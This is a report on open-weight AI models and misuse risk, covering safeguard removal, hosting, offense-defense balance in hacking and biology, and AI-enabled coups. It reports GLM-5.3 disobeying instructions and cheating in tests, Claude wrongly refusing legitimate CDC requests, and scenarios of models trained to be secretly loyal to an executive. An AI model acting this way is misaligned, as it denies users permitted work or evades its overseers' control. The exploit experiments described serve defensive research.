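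The removal may have come too late in training to do more. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. If so, Moonshot left material out of the later stage, but the base model had already learned whatever was in the earlier one. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning. Moonshot was also trying to make the model a better programmer, and understanding code well is part of understanding how to break it.

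Someone who holds the weights could probably restore the model's lost skill in hacking more easily than in biology. A model can learn hacking by practice, as GLM-5.3 did, because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, which it can't do for a pathogen. Moonshot's scores are for the model as published, so they don't show how much retraining it would take to recover the 9.5 points. Retraining such a large model requires hardware that most opportunistic attackers don't have.

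### Licences

A licence sets the developer's legal conditions for using the weights. It can forbid particular uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and take them to court. The threat of a lawsuit deters an identifiable company with assets, but a ransomware gang is already breaking the law and has little reason to care about breaching a licence.

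Some developers do not try to limit misuse through the licence. GLM-5.2 carries the MIT licence, as Sivesind (2026) notes in *Alert*, and so does GLM-5.3. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. It does not list forbidden uses, so someone who uses either model for fraud breaks the law but not the licence.

Where a licence forbids misuse, the developer may be able to recognise its own model in somebody else's product. Researchers can mark a model's weights, or compare two models to establish whether one was derived from the other. The UK AI Security Institute likens this to taking fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which is useful even though a determined person can avoid leaving any. These methods help after the harm has occurred, and only if the investigator can examine the suspect model or its output.

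### Download sites and cloud companies

A site such as Hugging Face can require people to log in, check uploaded files for hidden threats, and remove models. But a popular model spreads fast, so many people may already have copies by the time it is removed. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month. They contrast this with a faulty update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

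Most people who use a very large open-weight model will do so through a hosting company, which can monitor them and refuse their requests as the developer of a closed model can. The host can also install safeguards made by others, such as Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026. Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

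Hosts compete, however, and a customer refused by one can try the next. Suppose 20 companies host the same model and each independently has a 90% chance of turning away a particular criminal. The chance that at least one accepts him is about 88%. Shared blocklists or common legal duties would reduce that chance, but they would also leave an honest customer who is banned by mistake with no other host to use.

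A company that rents out machines can see less of how a model is used than a host can. It knows who pays and how much computing they use, but a customer who loads the weights themselves need not send their requests through any system the company monitors. The company can refuse to rent to a known criminal and end the contract if victims complain, but it has no such control over someone who runs the weights on their own machines.

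### The cost of hardware

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3. Chip makers, cloud companies and governments that restrict chip exports all influence who can get that many. If one accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 64 cost $192 an hour. A profitable extortion gang could afford that, and a state agency could afford it easily. A teenager experimenting at home or a volunteer who maintains a software library probably could not afford it for long.

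Hardware requirements make refusals by hosts more important. A small-time criminal who cannot run Kimi K3 has to rent access from a company that can, and that company can turn him away. He can run a small model himself, without a host. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

The hardware obstacle also shrinks as developers get more ability out of fewer weights. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion and is much better at hacking. At one byte per weight, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the memory needed to hold the model fell from 744 gigabytes to 320 in about two months. The hardware needed to run a particular model may therefore limit its misuse for years, even though a model with the same ability may need much less hardware within months.

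### When removable safeguards are worth having

Since sophisticated adversaries can strip a model's safeguards, a developer might wonder why it should include any. Commey's answer is that safeguards can still deter opportunistic attackers, and that this may be worth more than the inconvenience to everybody else. He compares two open releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with almost none. The safeguarded release is better when this quantity is positive:

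(δm − βfd − Δb)/ρ + ΔI

Here m is the yearly harm that opportunistic attackers would do with the unrestricted model, and δ is the share of that harm that safeguards deter. d is the model's defensive value, f is the share of that value that safeguards obstruct, and β converts lost defence into harm. Δb is the yearly value of other lost benefits, such as convenience. Dividing these yearly amounts by the discount rate, ρ, gives their discounted total. ΔI is the extra irreversible loss from releasing the model without safeguards.

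In Commey's baseline, misuse causes harm of 0.62 a year, and safeguards deter 62% of it, or 0.38. They also obstruct 13% of a defensive value of 1.50, a loss of 0.20 with β set to 1. Other lost benefits come to 0.06.

| Yearly effect of safeguards | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse deterred | 0.62 × 0.62 | +0.38 |
| Defence lost | 1 × 0.13 × 1.50 | −0.20 |
| Other benefits lost | 0.40 − 0.34 | −0.06 |
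| Balance, before rounding | | +0.13 |

With ρ at 0.35, the yearly balance is worth 0.37 in total. Adding 0.14 for irreversible losses gives 0.51 in favour of safeguards.

These numbers are illustrative too. If everything else stays the same, safeguards stop being worthwhile when they deter less than about a third of opportunistic misuse or obstruct more than about a quarter of defensive work. A model that refuses to read attack logs could plausibly obstruct that much. This is less likely for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because defenders who have the weights can remove the refusals too.

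An altered copy on a public website lets both attackers and defenders avoid the safeguards. If the safeguards deterred attackers and obstructed defenders half as much as in the baseline, the yearly balance would still be slightly positive, at about 0.03. But if most attackers found the altered copy while hospitals and small firms used the official one, the safeguards would mainly obstruct the people they were meant to protect.

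Removable safeguards have uses besides deterring attackers. The UK AI Security Institute points out that they prevent accidental harm and give companies something to build into their own products. For example, a school that sets up a homework assistant wants a model that refuses harmful requests, and has no reason to remove the refusals.

### Who can still refuse

With a closed model, the same company usually trains the model, runs it and deals with its customers. An open release can divide that work among a company that trains the model, a website that distributes it, someone who modifies it and another company that runs the modified version in a product. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. He founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and supports open weights.

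| Party | What it controls | What it can refuse after release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and whether to publish | Its own hosted customers, and future releases |
| Distributor | The download page and checks on files | New downloads from its own site |
| Modifier | Changes to its copy | To make or share a more dangerous version |
| Operator | The data and tools the model can reach, human approval, and logs | Its own users' requests |

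The operator has the most useful remaining power because it can refuse a specific act. Buytaert gives the example of an AI agent that proposes deleting an article from a website. The model may produce the command, but the website's software determines whether the agent has permission to run it and whether anyone can undo the deletion. An operator can require a person to approve such actions even if the model has no trained refusals.

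Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol all have separate legal duties. The comparison suits an ordinary business product, where several parties stand between the model and a possible victim. It works less well for a criminal who downloads the weights, removes the model's refusals and runs it at home. He is the modifier, operator and user, so nobody else can refuse him, though courts can punish him afterwards if the police find him.

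Even in a business product, a victim may struggle to establish who was at fault. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many parties in several countries, any of which can add a harmful behaviour. If a hosted assistant leaks patients' records because an unknown party planted a hidden instruction in the model, the hospital, the host and the original developer can each blame someone else.

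Buytaert would allow publication by default and block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he expected one to do so eventually. Somebody would have to test a model before publication to know whether it did. In August, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models covered certain closed ones and, so far, no open ones.

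## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model

Testing a model before release can show that it is good at finding software flaws, but both attackers and the teams that fix flaws want that skill. Which side gains more depends on whether each could have found the flaws without the model, and on what each can do with the flaws it finds.

### Factors that decide who benefits

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research makes misuse more likely and when it helps to prevent it. Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the result themselves or got it from other attackers. It also gives them little if they cannot use the result, perhaps because they never read the paper or because it describes only one step of a process that also takes money and other expertise. Attackers can sometimes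 use defensive research too, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to avoid it.

The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing model weights probably extends the zone to less capable people than publishing a paper does. Readers must understand a paper on software flaws to use it, but an AI agent can do much of the work for someone who lacks that understanding.

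Defenders may also have the knowledge already or be unable to use it. Even if they learn something new and useful from publication, it protects people only if enough people work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it reaches those who need it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Landlords could learn about the weakness the same day as burglars, but the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

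Software flaws are much easier to deal with. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

They warned AI researchers not to assume that the same case holds for AI. Both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against their misuse. But a software update can't stop people from believing a convincing fake news story.

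Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common defence of publication, that somebody else has published something similar or soon will. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which conflicts with marginal-risk assessment. Their rule would prevent a series of small steps from adding up to a large risk, but it does little to help a developer whose rivals will publish regardless of its decision.

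### What happens when both sides search harder

A cheap, capable model gives attackers and defenders more searching power at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They write the expected success of an attack as:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and F describes how the two determine the result. Some older definitions assumed that only the ratio mattered, so that if $3 million of attack could overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million could overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why this assumption can fail. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go round it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective, even if the invader's budget also doubles.

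Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and the search for unknown software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. The attacker initially gets better at reaching places the defender has not covered, but eventually the defender covers nearly everything. They do not expect this pattern in every conflict. They think it may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence.

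A simpler calculation shows how the pattern can arise in software. Suppose attackers and defenders each find a share p of a program's flaws, independently of one another, and defenders repair a fraction r of those they find. The share of all flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not repaired is then:

p(1 − rp)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open to attack if defenders repair all they find | Open to attack if defenders repair half |
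|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Better searching always helps attackers if defenders repair half or less of what they find. The public record of Project Glasswing shows fixes for less than 1% of reported findings. Even if the true figure is many times higher, finding more flaws could still make open-source projects less safe.

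Two people who search with the same model will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can therefore find much of what an attacker would find, which a maintainer without the model could not do as easily. If both sides found exactly the same share p of all flaws, and the defender repaired a share r of those in time, attackers could use only p(1 − r) of the total, or none if the defender repaired them all. This is a good argument for giving maintainers the models that attackers use, provided somebody has time to write the fixes.

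### From a flaw to a break-in or a repair

An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. The attacker then has to find a target that runs the vulnerable program, deliver the exploit, and carry out the intrusion without being stopped. For example, a thief who has broken into a retailer's web server may need to move through several other machines to reach the customer database.

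A defender who knows about the same flaw has to write a fix that does not break the program, then the maker has to release it and users have to install it. The maker has to repair every serious flaw, because a single one that gets the attacker to his target is enough. But a defender can also stop an attack at any other stage, for instance by keeping the customer database on a network that the web server cannot reach.

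AI models speed up finding a flaw, building an exploit and writing a fix more than they speed up installing the fix. The first three steps are work on code, and a computer can check much of the result. Installing a fix may require a hospital, for example, to turn off a scanner that patients need. As models improve, the delay before installation is likely to make up more of the time that systems stay exposed.

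### How far GLM-5.3 gets

GLM-5.3 is the best-tested example of an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, reports that its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected late in training. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws. Z.ai also tried it on 269 real software projects, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the flaws it found were about 40 years old.

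Anthropic tested the next step, building exploits. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, did so in 56 (about 14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could explain a difference that small.

The government body CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, in a 17 September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

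The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks in 13 simulated networks based on real incidents, each requiring a series of dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of them at least once. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

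Succeeding "at least once" is more useful to a criminal who attacks thousands of small firms and can accept many failures than to a spy who targets one well-guarded ministry and may get only a few attempts before somebody notices.

Irregular also found evidence that some tests may overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws, for attackers and defenders alike. Its researchers put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Memorizing the original code can help a model spot what was changed, but it helps much less when the original contains the flaw, as it usually does in real projects.

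GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers had forbidden it to. This disobedience matters more to defenders than to most criminals. A hospital that lets an AI agent inspect its network needs the agent to obey restrictions, such as staying away from machines that keep patients alive. Irregular advises organisations to test whether the model obeys such restrictions before giving it wider access.

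### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox browser, including fixes that have not yet reached users. Between a fix's publication and its delivery, a period known as the patch gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new and try to work out what was wrong.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack in an offline environment.

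GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. The fastest success took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

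The $1,000 leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. Its research on Firefox cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each version, including preliminary tests and building the offline environment. A small-time criminal starting from nothing would probably not have succeeded for $1,000. But somebody who has built such a setup can reuse, sell or publish it, and then the $1,000 figure is the relevant one.

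Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might have worked. The result does show that success against one browser does not reliably predict success against another.

In the most recent versions of Firefox, the flaw revealed by a published fix did not by itself let the model read the file, because other protections in the browser still blocked it. Every attack on those versions therefore also used a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The repair should make later attacks harder. The open-weight model therefore also helped defenders by exposing the flaw.

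Faster releases would give attackers less time to exploit a published fix before users receive it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a fix is public for seven days before users can get it, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for at least five days. With an update every three and a half days, the exposure would fall to a day and a half, plus however long each user takes to install the update.

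Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. That would close the gap between publication and release, but fewer outsiders could check the fix beforehand. It also would not protect people who install updates late, because the update itself contains the corrected program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover useful information from Windows updates without seeing the original code. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on that task but expects the problem to grow.

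Every fix from a program like Glasswing can therefore help attackers for a while. A company that installs the fix the same day is safer than before, but one that waits three months may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Epoch AI makes no claim about which effect is larger overall, and an experiment on one browser could not measure that.

### The autumn of 2026

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening rather than a sudden jump. Blanco reported that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

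Lambert was answering alarming predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had called the prospect of criminals or hostile states obtaining Mythos "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

Over the following weeks, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, where programmers store and share code. Reports of hacks also rose. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

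Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his claim on 30 October. He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He said he was no expert on cybersecurity. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he thought he should have given more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability.

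He had reasons not to abandon his earlier view. Cryptocurrency companies have a long history of losing money to hackers, so one more theft is weak evidence about a new model. He took a report that incident responders were under strain as a sign that people were working to repair the internet. On the Firefox experiment, he pointed out that an attacker with an exploit still needs to set up a website and get people to visit it.

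The disclosures alone cannot show whether attackers or defenders gained more. People often report flaws so that others can repair them. Defenders using closed models may have found some of October's flaws, in which case those flaws are not evidence about the effects of releasing GLM-5.3. But attackers can also learn from disclosures where to look, so a month of useful defensive work could have been followed by more break-ins at organisations that were slow to install the fixes.

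Lambert's prediction is also hard to check against the news, because an acceleration in something as common as cybercrime can do a lot of damage without any one disaster that everyone notices.

Investigators usually cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one. A victim's records contain commands and files, but a command looks the same whether a person, GLM-5.3 or Claude wrote it. A hosted provider may recognise an attack in its own records, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model himself leaves no such records with anyone else. Published cases therefore include a smaller share of attacks with open models than of attacks with hosted ones.

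For this reason, Lambert's early evidence was weaker than it looked. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 100 serious attacks by early October, and each had a 1% chance of being publicly traced to it. The chance that none would have been traced is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The lack of publicly traced attacks was therefore evidence against a catastrophe that everyone would have noticed, but very little evidence against a hundred ordinary break-ins.

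Looking for traceable attacks may also miss some of the ways models help criminals. Saxe argued that most of the criminal economy is not limited by any one task, but that private AI agents could help it with many tasks at once. A gang might use a model to sort stolen passwords, write messages to victims and keep its servers running. The gang could then carry out more attacks, even though no single attack would depend on the model.

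Even if attacks measurably rose, researchers would need to estimate how many would have happened without the release. One way is to check whether attacks rose more among criminals who had no good substitute, such as those who could not afford resold access. Without such a comparison, the record of autumn 2026 cannot show how much of any increase came from open weights.

### Why biology is harder to defend

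Lawfare advises governments to focus on tightening the security of government and private systems. This is reasonable for software, but there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a new disease.

Vaccines are the closest equivalent to software patches, but they take far longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally quick. A year later, about half the world's population was fully vaccinated. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. HIV still has no vaccine after more than four decades of research.

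Attackers also face delays, because making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A model can explain a procedure without enabling a beginner to carry it out. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on how much the model's advice helps someone who could not have succeeded without it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) addresses part of this question. It describes OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as a hostile holder could, which included training the model on biology tasks with web search. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high capability. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

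The method was sound because it tested what the model could do after a holder modified it, not just which requests the published version would comply with. But the result applies only to gpt-oss, and much more capable open-weight models have come out since. It also measured the model's performance in tests rather than what a person could do with its help.

Two studies published in 2026 looked at people without a background in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave some of them AI models and others only the internet, and set both groups biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and on several tests they did better than experts who had only the internet.

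The difference largely disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but that could be due to chance.

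Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of information did. This may no longer be true, because the laboratory trial used models from the middle of that year, and later models may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes and explaining how to correct them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. According to the report, it is also hard to judge how much the physical obstacles to making such weapons still protect people. The companies' safeguards offer less protection once a model's weights are public.

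Biological defenders would also lose less than software defenders if a developer withheld the weights of such a model. Vaccine makers and public health laboratories are relatively few and easy to identify, so a provider can check who they are and give them hosted access. Software maintainers are far more scattered. Still, a laboratory in a poor country may be unable to pay for hosted access, or may not want to depend on a foreign company during an outbreak.

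### When release favours defenders

The speed of repair determines how much harm extra attackers can do. Suppose attackers hit each unprotected system at a rate of a per year, and it takes T years to protect it. The chance that a particular system is hit first is:

1 − e^(−aT)

If the rate of attack, a, is 0.5 per year and the repair takes a week, the chance of an attack before the repair is about 1%. If the repair takes two years, the chance is 63%. Doubling the rate of attack raises these figures to about 2% and 86%. Attackers' gain from a new model therefore adds little risk for a browser that updates every week, but a lot for factory equipment that its owner updates every two years.

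Releasing a model can change both the rate of attack and the time to repair. If it doubles the rate and halves the time, the chance of an attack before the repair stays the same. Release helps the defender only if it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attack. This is possible where the delay comes from finding flaws or writing fixes, which a model can help with, but unlikely where the repair has to wait for a power station's next planned shutdown.

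The formula treats all successful attacks as equally serious. The table adds the possible damage and the tools defenders already have, with rough judgements for four kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Speed of repair | How protection spreads | Damage from one success | What defenders have without open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browsers | Days or weeks | Mostly automatic updates | Serious, usually recoverable | Strong hosted models for large firms, less for volunteers |
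| Attacks on industrial equipment | Months or years | One site at a time | Can include deaths | Some specialist firms, often little at small utilities |
| Fraud against individuals | No complete repair | Banks can protect many customers at once | Usually limited to a few victims | Good tools at banks, few at home |
| Engineered pathogens | Months or years, if at all | Vaccination of whole populations | Possibly millions of deaths | Public laboratories and vaccine makers with verified access |

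Browser security comes closest to favouring release. Browser makers can fix flaws quickly, most users get the fixes automatically, and a successful attack rarely causes permanent disaster. Release would also give many small projects a tool they could not otherwise use. Hugging Face had a similar need when the hosted models it tried refused to read its attack records.

Industrial equipment is a harder case, because the small utilities that most need help are often the slowest to install a fix. An open-weight model could help a water company find its weak points, but attackers could find the same ones long before the company replaced its old controllers. Unless somebody also pays for the repairs, release probably favours the attackers. The case against release is much stronger for engineered pathogens, because repair is slow and the damage could be so large. Defenders also have other ways to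 get the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot give them to a maintainer and refuse a would-be poisoner, because both can download the same file. If a model is dangerous in biology, its usefulness for repairing browsers is a weak reason to publish it unchanged. The developer could instead train a version without the dangerous biological knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small models, and publish that.

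## When the company or government in charge is the danger

When a developer withholds a model because strangers might misuse it, the developer's executives can still use it, and so can a government that buys or demands access. Controlled access therefore protects the public from criminals by trusting whoever controls the model. This is sensible for most crimes, since a large AI company has little reason to commit them. It works badly if a few people at the top of a company or government want to use the model to take power, because the policy leaves them in control of it.

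### Why taking power has needed so many people

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very advanced AI, makes this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

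A refusal can matter even when it does not stop the order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. The prosecutor lost his job, but the public learned of the refusals at once, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within weeks. Obedient AI systems doing the three officials' work would have carried out the order without any refusal for the public to learn about.

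Forethought describes several ways advanced AI could remove this protection. For example, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. This could begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

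A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy and deploy a model that had it.

Exclusive access could be dangerous even if no army used AI widely. A few people with AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons might take control of military systems others had built, or secretly build their own. Forethought thinks a small group would find this hard if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could keep the group in check.

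All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument combines well-documented evidence from ordinary coups with a much less certain forecast about AI. But a milder version of the problem does not require a robot army. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, an elected leader could watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents, without relying on officials who might object.

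### Who can refuse inside a closed system

When a company keeps its weights private, several parties could still refuse to take part in an abuse of power. Each has a weakness.

| Who could refuse | How | What can override the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It declines the request | The company can retrain it or use a version without trained refusals |
| Employees | They object, resign, warn the public or decline to do the work | Managers can dismiss them, keep them uninformed or give the work to AI |
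| The company | It turns down a contract or closes an account | A government can threaten its other business, compel it to supply the model or find another supplier |
| Courts | They rule that a demand or use is illegal | Cases take months, judges often defer on national security, and officials may disobey |
| The state | It inspects, regulates or prosecutes the company | The company can hide what it has, or the officials in charge may be the ones abusing it |

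Refusals by the model and by staff have separate rows in the table, but they are not fully independent. The company trains the model and employs the staff, so one determined chief executive might remove both obstacles. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can already use model versions with few safeguards, and it expects access to the strongest models to narrow as they become more dangerous. Narrower access would make theft harder but leave fewer employees able to notice what the executives were doing.

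Employees have sometimes persuaded a company to refuse work they objected to. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, and other companies took over the work.

A government refused by one company can turn to a willing competitor, just as a customer turned away by one host of an open-weight model can try the next. Forethought nevertheless advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup. This protects a state from a treacherous company, but also makes it easier for an abusive state to get around one that refuses.

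### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested most of these refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account and sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, broadly the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human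 decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions and could not directly see how the department used Claude Gov. The system recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring software could not block anything. A company can therefore keep a model's weights private and still give up most of its provider safeguards when it serves a powerful customer.

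In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

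Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

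Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the formal supply chain risk designation in March as the first applied to an American company. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The punishment could cost Anthropic far more than the defence agreement was worth, and a company with less money might have given in.

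The government also had a serious argument. Voters choose who directs the armed forces, but they don't choose who runs Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. Commanders also need to know how their tools will behave, and during an operation they could not easily tell a model's principled refusal from a fault or sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas raised a similar worry when the appeals court heard the case in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said of the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

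The department cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. The incident is a good example of wrongful refusal, but the district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence.

### What the courts decided

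Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude after the government installed it. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The court held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process beforehand.

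The court also said that the department was free to choose another supplier. Its ruling therefore protects a company from being punished across the rest of its business for refusing, but does not let the company stop the department from doing the same work with someone else's model.

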